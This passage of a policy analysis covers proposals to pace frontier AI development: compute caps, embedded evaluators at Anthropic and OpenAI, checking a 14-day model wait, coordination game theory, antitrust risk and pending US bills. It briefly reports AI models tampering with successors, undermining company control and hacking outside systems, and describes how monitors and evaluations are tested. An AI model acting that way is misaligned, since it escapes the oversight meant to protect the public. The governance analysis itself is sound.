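The first column is fairly close to what is known about Anthropic. The company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). But R&D in the filing can include safety research, so an outsider can't use these figures to check a cap.

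When a developer must hold back depends on what counts as improving capabilities. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves them, even if it also improves safety, so the data filter from the previous section would count against the cap whatever the engineer intended. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that the simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does. They exempt some safety and product work so that companies can still make their models safer and sell them. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. They mostly ignore jobs that use little computing power.

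Advocates like caps because companies could adopt them now, before anyone has a reliable way to judge a safety case. A cap also restricts research that a limit on finished models would miss. A lab held at a capability ceiling can keep collecting better training methods and use them all when the ceiling rises, whereas a cap leaves it fewer chips for the experiments that produce those methods. If either caps or deployment lags turned out to be much more politically feasible, elifland and romeo would push for that one.

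*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives some support to the idea that fewer chips mean slower progress. In its simple model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the task lengths that AI can complete, because researchers need chips to find better methods. However, the model excludes the possibility that AI could improve its own software at an accelerating pace without more chips, which is one of the main dangers a cap is meant to reduce.

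In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) reaches a less favorable result for caps. Gan models a lab that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, shifting chips from customers to safety research reduces it to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. Larsen and Dean propose nearly the opposite, giving customers more chips. But Gan's model limits how long any capability may be delayed, so it cannot show what a long slowdown would achieve. It also assumes that more safety research reliably reduces the danger, which Lifland and his colleagues doubt will happen quickly enough.

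A cap on the percentage also weakens as a company grows. Going from 66% to 15% cuts the computing power for capability research by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total computing power doubles every year, that research will have as much as before in a little over two years. To avoid this, Westover suggests a fixed limit of 10% of what companies spend on computing at the end of 2026.

Companies could cheat by calling capability research safety work, or by running it on chips that belong to someone else. Larsen and Dean admit that their basic method would not withstand a determined company, but think that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all the company's computing power, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%, or two-fifths more than it is allowed. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues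 that a company could break almost any limit on research by using chips that nobody is monitoring. For example, staff could run a new model on an unrecorded cluster during a mandatory waiting period.

The cap includes no criterion for when it should end. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. Westover would use a cap or a deployment lag as a stopgap while researchers develop a science of risk assessment. If they succeed, safety cases could become a much better basis for deciding who may go ahead.

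| | Thresholds with safety conditions | Shared capability ceiling | Limit relative to people | AI R&D compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Amodei | Pachocki | Altman and Brockman | Larsen and Dean |
| What to measure | A model's capabilities, and whether safety and security match them | Perplexity and other measurements | AI's intelligence compared with people's, possibly using perplexity | The share of computing power that goes to improving capabilities |
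| Who sets the level | Lawmakers and government | AI companies, through an industry standard | Not settled | Companies at first, perhaps lawmakers later |
| What lets work resume | Better safety and security | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | Proof of sufficient safeguards at each threshold | Research continues under the cap, which has no set end |
| How to game it | Test the model badly, or find a lenient auditor | Worsen the score on purpose, or add abilities after pretraining | Keep raising the limit, or run more copies | Relabel research as safety work, or use unrecorded chips |

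## Checking from inside a company that it keeps its word

Outsiders couldn't tell whether a company was following most of the limits described so far. Customers notice when a product launches late, but they can't see which model a researcher used, how many chips went to capability research, or whether a training run was really ready to start in November. A company that has slowed down can look the same as one that has hit a bug or is keeping its best model to itself. Rivals can't see these things either. If OpenAI's managers can't tell whether Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for research, they have to plan as if it doesn't.

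The usual kind of outside testing doesn't help much, because until recently evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests miss damage a misaligned model could do inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. They also miss company procedures that matter, such as whether monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, notes that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Tests of finished models are even less useful for checking a slowdown, since they show what a model can do but not when its training ended or who used it next.

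This is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability" of any promise to pace.

### What Amodei proposed

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company won't publish all its records for anyone to check because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as figures on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Embedded evaluators are a compromise, in which a few outsiders see the material and everyone else relies on their account of it.

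Under Amodei's plan, the evaluators would check whether a company keeps its commitments as well as whether its models are safe. They would have desks in the company's offices, examine the same models as its staff, and write their own reports. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this a "second opinion free of commercial incentives". The access would also be ongoing, which matters because a company has to respect a waiting period or a compute cap every week, and a single visit shows only how things stood at the time. Evaluators who are there all year also learn what is normal. If researchers usually get a new model after five days, the evaluators will notice when researchers get one after a day.

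Amodei cites banking as the precedent. In the United States, federal examiners work inside the largest banks year-round. They can inspect a bank's records, and their agencies can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its managers. The law keeps most of their findings confidential. Embedded evaluators at AI companies, by contrast, can publish what they find but cannot order anyone to fix it.

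### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access and compared the team to resident bank examiners. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was in early talks with several more organizations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

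METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research came out on November 5 and drew on access from August 12 to October 29. The project began a month before Amodei's essay, so it is only partly a test of the new arrangement. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the access was better than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

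Brinsa describes a discrepancy that nobody could have found from outside the company. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a confidential version that METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more definite than the confidential one.

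METR also disagreed mildly with Anthropic in public, and Anthropic let it publish the disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The redactions are a bigger problem. METR writes that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from the assessment, which sounds broader than the narrow redactions Anthropic described in October. The project may still have been running on older terms. Anthropic said it removed so much of the key evidence because the details could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to tell readers about the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But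 Brinsa reports that METR conceded readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, had argued against this kind of report six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. Companies could then copy one another's safety methods, and scientists who don't profit from faster AI could join the argument about standards. Readers could also tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one, which is hard from a verdict alone. This last benefit may matter most to a company that wants rivals to believe it has slowed down.

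### Four assessors at OpenAI

Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get employee-like access at OpenAI too. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations, each with its own assignment:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
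- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It also plans to test the software that monitors the models.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses to check whether its models are aligned.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

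Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls all four evaluators good choices but says the program does not meet Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, and he repeats a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Transluce agrees about the access, which it describes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* as "not comparable" to an employee's.

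The limits on talking to staff are a particular problem for anyone checking a promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk in substance. An engineer who knows about a broken promise may not be on the list, and may not want the company to know about the conversation. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

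OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also said it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors get "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Both sides may be right, since an assessor could get deep access to one training run and still know little about the rest of the company.

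| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Whatever OpenAI agrees each assignment needs. Transluce can request more, and OpenAI decides |
| Scope | Broad risk assessments. Amodei also wants evaluators to check commitments and report incidents | One subject each, all to do with alignment, monitoring or training |
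| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| Publication | METR publishes. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | Assessors publish. OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays. Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Payment | METR took no fee for its autumn assessment, but received free use of Anthropic's models | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers its computing costs |
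| After a bad finding | METR can publish it, but cannot make Anthropic act | Assessors can publish it. Transluce can also take disputes to a board committee |

Transluce's publication terms don't cover the models a company keeps to itself, which matter most for pacing because they may be building their successors. However, its complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has the power to stop a release. A bad finding could therefore lead to action even if it isn't published, as long as the committee is willing to overrule the company's managers.

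It is not clear that any other frontier company has followed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in which Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But the assessment covered a single month and took place long before Amodei's call. The companies that signed the White House accord in September also promised to use outside auditors or evaluators, but they could do that without hosting anyone permanently.

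### How to check a 14-day wait

Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about verifying most safety claims, because companies state them too vaguely to prove or disprove. Anthropic's 14-day wait is more specific. Suppose the company says that a model finished training on March 1 and that researchers began using it to improve future models on March 15. An embedded evaluator could test that claim with four kinds of record.

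An evaluator can use training logs and saved checkpoints to find when the wait began. It began when the last job changed the weights of the model version that researchers received. If that was a post-training run on March 6, the wait for that version lasted only nine days.

Access permissions show who could use the model on each day. The evaluator would need to include automated agents' accounts, since agents now do much of the research. According to Brinsa, METR's autumn assessment already used the date on which a model became available to most Anthropic employees. That date is too late for this purpose, because a pretraining team of 30 people could get the model on March 3 even if most of the company had to wait until March 15.

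The evaluator would next check records of what people asked the model to do, because safety and security teams may use it during the wait. Suppose those teams ran 20,000 sessions. If the evaluator reads 300 at random and finds nothing wrong, up to 1% of all the sessions, or 200, could still have broken the rule, at a 95% confidence level. One of those might have produced a set of training tasks for the next model. It would be better to also trace which model helped write the code, data and experiment plans that went into the next model. The company would have to record this from the start, because nobody could reliably reconstruct it a month later.

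The evaluator also needs to know how much computing power the new model used. Suppose it ran for 10,000 chip-hours during the two weeks, but the recorded sessions account for only 7,000. Someone would have to explain the other 3,000. The explanation could be harmless, such as chips kept ready but unused, or the hours could come from research that bypassed the logs.

Even a careful evaluator could miss a breach. This comparison leaves out any chips missing from the company's records, so the evaluator would also want to see the bills from cloud providers. A safety tester could tell a colleague in conversation about a training trick the model suggested. If Anthropic released the model during the 14 days, a researcher could use it through an ordinary customer account. The company also produces all four kinds of record itself, so an evaluator who sees only a summary has to trust whoever wrote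 it.

Conversations would help fill these gaps. Employees "help you find your blind spots", Von Arx told NPR. Searching Slack for the model's code name between March 1 and March 15 might turn up a breach faster than any of the logs.

METR has already seen several of these kinds of data at Anthropic, so the check looks feasible there if the company agrees. At OpenAI, none of the four assignments covers which models researchers use or how the company divides its computing power. OpenAI would have to widen one of them before anybody could check a similar promise.

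The result should also be easier to publish than METR's autumn assessment, because a competitor could learn almost nothing about how to train a better model from a finding like "the wait held, with two exceptions." The dates could reveal when a new model is coming, but the evaluator could leave them out until its release.

### What bank supervisors have that evaluators lack

Karpf objected that bank supervisors are backed by the threat of government fines, while an AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily can send them home. He also expects money to corrupt the relationship while they are there. Anthropic has advertised entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth of that for similar work alongside its staff, they will eventually apply for a job there. US law addresses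 this problem in banking by making senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. OpenAI's rules for its assessors also provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

Others doubt METR's independence in particular. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. By its own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic had about 5,600 in July according to LinkedIn, or more than 900 for each of the six evaluators.

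Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR can easily meet the first criterion. Whether it meets the second is harder to judge, because an organization that studies frontier models can't do much without access to them. Having a small team is also a limitation, though less so for checking a waiting period, since a team of six can search logs covering thousands of people.

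So far METR has not behaved like a captured evaluator. It published its disagreement about the warning threshold and told readers how much evidence Anthropic had removed. But neither disclosure stopped a product launch or a training run. A better test of METR's independence, and of Anthropic's tolerance for criticism, would be a report that the company had broken a promise just before a major release.

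Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. The comparison supports a slightly different conclusion from his, because the law already required Enron to have an outside auditor and regulators could punish fraud. Andersen was compromised largely because Enron chose it and paid it tens of millions of dollars a year, about half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Congress responded by restricting what else auditors could sell to their clients and creating a board to inspect the auditors.

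Amodei's answer to Karpf is that the law should require embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz reports that in November Amodei made evaluators with employee-like access the third of his five principles for legislation. Those principles would also let the government block training or deployment, so a bad finding might have consequences. Amodei adds that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes, so a company with a clean report could still be sued.

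Such a law would answer the objection that Anthropic can throw its evaluators out. It would not fix the Enron problem if companies could still pick their own evaluators and replace the strict ones. A public agency could instead assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry, much as banks pay fees that fund some of their federal supervisors.

Legal power also helps only if somebody uses it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. They had the authority to make the bank act on them, but they did not press hard enough or soon enough. METR doesn't have that authority. If it found that Anthropic had broken its 14-day wait, it could at most publish the finding, or leave and explain why.

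## Getting rival companies to slow down together

Evaluators can tell a company's rivals that it has slowed down, but the rivals still have to decide whether to follow. The employees who signed the July statement said there was "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and Axios called the problem "the classic prisoner's dilemma". If Axios is right, good evaluators won't be enough to solve it.

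### Two kinds of race

In a prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing, whether or not its rival slows down. So both companies race, even though they would both be better off if they both slowed down. In an assurance game, a company would rather slow down if its rival does too, and it races only because it isn't sure the rival will. The table scores the possible outcomes for one of two companies, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

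| Outcome for the company | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
| It races and its rival slows down | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It slows down and its rival races | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in their top two scores. Axios chose its label because everyone may be safer slowing down together, while anyone who slows down alone risks defeat, but that is true in both games. To tell them apart, you would have to know what a company would do once its rival had slowed down.

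Suppose a company in the assurance game thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*. On average, slowing down scores 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better if *p* is above one half. Verification helps by raising *p*. A joint slowdown is harder to achieve with more rivals. If there are four, and each independently has an 80% chance of slowing down, the chance that all of them do is 41%.

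In the prisoner's dilemma, racing scores one point more than slowing down at every value of *p*, so proof that the rival has slowed down gives a company no reason to do the same. Verification can still help if the companies deal with each other repeatedly. For example, two companies might agree to slow down for a year, with scores counted monthly and each company going back to racing if it catches the other cheating. If both keep the agreement, each gets 36 points. A company that cheats from the first day gets 4 points a month until its rival finds out and 2 a month after that, so it gains only if it can hide the cheating for more than six months. If evaluators expose it after one month, it ends up with 26 points.

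The threat of retaliation is weaker near the end of the agreement, when a company that cheats has little left to lose. It also fails if a company believes that a short lead, such as three months, would put it permanently out of reach, because it won't care what its rivals do afterwards. Verification is therefore likely to work better while full recursive self-improvement still looks some way off.

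In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did so, which fits the assurance game. Lawfare points out that it is unusual for a market leader to say it is prepared to halt its most lucrative products on that condition. Altman told reporters in July that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

These statements are weak evidence, though. In both columns, a company gains when its rival slows down, so it has a reason to sound cooperative even if it intends to race. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about assurance games in 1990.

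The companies may also value the outcomes differently. On the day the employees' statement appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Someone with that view may see less to gain from a slowdown, though Meta's chief scientist signed the statement.

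### What companies have done alone

Actions that require a sacrifice from a company are better evidence than statements, and Anthropic's actions provide mixed evidence. In 2023, its original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures were not ready for a more dangerous model, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors raced ahead. Under the revised policy, the company would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

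Anthropic had replaced a promise that depended on its own safety work with one that depended partly on its rivals. In November it partly reversed that change with the six-week training delay and the 14-day wait, neither of which requires anyone else to act. Both are small compared with what Amodei wants from the whole industry, and he has called them experiments. A company in an assurance game might well make small sacrifices like these to show good faith and save the larger one for a joint agreement, but a company that wanted to look responsible without giving up much might do the same.

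OpenAI's pauses mostly followed trouble with its own models. Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training. In September he said that shifting the company's focus to safety would have drawbacks but be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). But rivals had reason for doubt. Later that month, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

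Amodei has another answer to the incentive problem, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Amodei says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, but the effect is plausible for a practice like publishing risk reports, which a company can adopt without giving up much.

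The Race to the Top is less likely to work for slowing down. Amodei admits that the strategy is more powerful for a leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. If Anthropic slowed down enough to fall behind, it would lose some of the influence that was supposed to get other companies to follow.

### Why an agreement may be illegal

The companies could agree on a common limit, but competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements between rivals. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists limits on output among the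 main antitrust risks for AI companies, along with dividing up markets and sharing sensitive information.

Governments have taken action against agreements to hold back technology before, although a promise to improve products more slowly is not quite a limit on output, since companies could still sell as much as they liked. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. EU law is more explicit. Article 101 of the EU treaty forbids agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

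In both cases, the companies held back something that protected the public, whereas AI companies would hold back something they consider dangerous. This difference may matter to a judge, but safety is not a reliable defense in the United States. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe. The Court replied, in effect, that Congress had already decided in favor of competition and that the engineers could not argue otherwise.

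In the EU, an agreement can qualify for an exemption if it brings benefits such as technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined how these rules would apply to cooperation between AI developers, including OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that got close to human-level AI first.

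On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of Musk's AI company) in a federal court in California. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The complaint alleges that the companies' deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and it contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses.

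By this account, Amodei's essay was the offer, and Altman accepted it. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for weeks. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety reasons. They object to companies slowing down together, which they say leaves subscribers with less progress for their money, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). To win, they will have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, not just that several executives expressed similar worries. Altman's reply to Amodei named no speed or date,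 which helps the defendants, but what the companies discussed during those weeks could matter more.

Vague terms help companies defend themselves in court but make a slowdown harder to coordinate. To trust one another, rivals need a numerical limit, a date and a way to check compliance, and a plaintiff would want the same details to prove that the companies had an agreement.

### Safer ways to cooperate

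Some kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. The Mercatus Center lists shared standards and safety testing among the AI collaborations that often help competition. Companies can also lobby together for a law slowing them all down, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when the lobbying aims to restrict competition.

*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that a professional body, like those for doctors or lawyers, could ban its members from building unsafe AI. A court might judge the ban under the rule of reason if the ban did not directly affect prices or output. The paper does not claim that the ban would survive, and the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the National Society of Professional Engineers shows why it might not.

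Uncertainty about antitrust law may already have limited safety work. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only public models. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that antitrust concerns may hinder similar tests of unreleased models, which matter most for pacing.

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives the department's view of a proposed collaboration. ProMarket recommends this for joint work on AI cyberdefense, to keep the group from becoming a front for a cartel. A favorable letter would make a government lawsuit unlikely but would not stop consumers from suing.

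New guidelines on collaboration between competitors might help a little. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) explains that the Biden administration withdrew the government's 2000 guidelines, including their "safety zones" for arrangements that officials would normally leave alone. Bringing the old guidelines back wouldn't be enough, because the general safety zone covered collaborations with no more than 20% of a market, and a slowdown needs nearly all the leading companies.

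Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety discussions. He thought it would help if officials mediated, but said they need only permit the talks, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The wording would matter a great deal, because a waiver that covered only discussions would let Anthropic and OpenAI compare training plans but might not protect them if they then agreed on a joint limit.

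The European Commission couldn't offer a similar waiver because the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Companies now have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is exempt. The closest thing to a safe harbor for standards agreed among competitors is guidance on environmental sustainability, not AI safety.

Critics of the companies distrust the request. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, Washington Monthly, 2026) calls it "a ruse". Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, says the AI giants want "cartel-like policy" (*AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, Information Age, 2026). A government could reduce the danger of a cartel by sending an official to every meeting, publishing the minutes and banning talk of prices or customers.

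### David Sacks: go ahead and slow down

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, answered Amodei and Altman within a day. He told them to go ahead and slow down, since they are the frontier, but to stop asking for anything in return. He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also rejected a government approval process, arguing that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies.

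Sacks is right that neither company needs permission to act alone, as Anthropic's November delay showed. But he also wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Antitrust law might forbid such an agreement between the two leading companies, and the consumers filed their lawsuit five days later. He can't consistently recommend an agreement while refusing to make it legal.

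Liability works best when a company does limited damage to somebody who can sue. It is a poor deterrent against a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, because a bankrupt company can't pay the full damages. Courts also act after the damage is done, while pacing is meant to gain time before it happens.

A partial test begins in the EU on December 9, 2026, when strict liability starts applying to software. People harmed by a defective product won't have to prove that its maker was careless. But the rules compensate only individuals, so Hugging Face couldn't use them to recover the costs of a break-in.

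Sacks had already attacked an approval agency in August, calling it "a DMV for AI" after the offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. He said it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. A slow agency would cost a company sales if it had a safe model ready, but people who want frontier AI to slow down are seeking some delay.

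### The White House accord

The Trump administration's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six executives signed on September 29. They were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it asks for:

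1. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that the models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

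The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to Basu.

A company could follow all four layers and still improve its models as fast as its chips allowed. The board committee comes closest to limiting speed, because it could delay a training run until staff fixed a problem, but the accord leaves that to each company.

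The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. The legal risk should be fairly low as long as they don't discuss how fast to develop AI. If they do, Trump's signature won't necessarily protect them. In a 1940 case, oil companies said federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to raise prices, but the Supreme Court ruled against them because Congress had not authorized it.

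### What Congress could change

A law could solve several of these problems. If every company has to obey the same limit, none has to trust the others' promises, and the companies are not conspiring when they comply. In the prisoner's dilemma above, any penalty of more than one point would make slowing down the better choice if the government catches every breach. If it catches only half of them, the penalty has to be more than two points.

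Under the first three of Amodei's five principles for legislation (risk assessments, tests and audits, and embedded evaluators), the government would mainly learn what companies are doing and how dangerous it is, though it could act on that information. The other two, the 60- to 90-day wait and the thresholds with safety conditions, would directly affect the rate of progress. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm, so he and Sacks are closer on that point than they appear in their exchanges.

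Anthropic's own lobbying had been more cautious. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The bill would not have required evaluators to have a license, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei's outline, which came six weeks later, would let the government block training or deployment that posed an "unacceptable" risk, which sounds much easier to show. But it is easier to write a strong outline than a strong bill, because an outline doesn't have to define terms like "unacceptable".

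The leaked bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording, which it called "not precise enough". The company has long preferred a single federal standard. According to The Decoder, co-founder Jack Clark said in 2025 that Anthropic had supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, only because federal lawmakers had made no progress.

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) says each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

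| Proposal | What sets it apart | Would it limit the rate of progress? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | No, though the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model | Not directly, since approval applies to releases |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Yes, if the government decides to require it |

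The SAFE AI Act is therefore the only one of the three written to pace the frontier in Amodei's sense. The MONITOR Act could delay products, but a company waiting for approval might still use its new model to build the next one.

Even under the SAFE AI Act, most measures would start only after 18 months. If METR's trend continued, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double five times before a limit applied, from 27 hours to more than 800, or about five months of full-time work. Congress could shorten the gap by starting with a simple temporary rule, such as a fixed waiting period, while the new regulator hired staff and wrote better rules.

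*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both the House and the Senate in January and that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republican votes. The accord he signed says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, but those measures don't include a limit on the pace of AI development.

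If Congress does nothing, the states could act. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that they have a political opening and a moral duty to do so. California's law and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Neither law limits how fast a company may improve its models. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that the commission could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

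### Who gains from a slowdown

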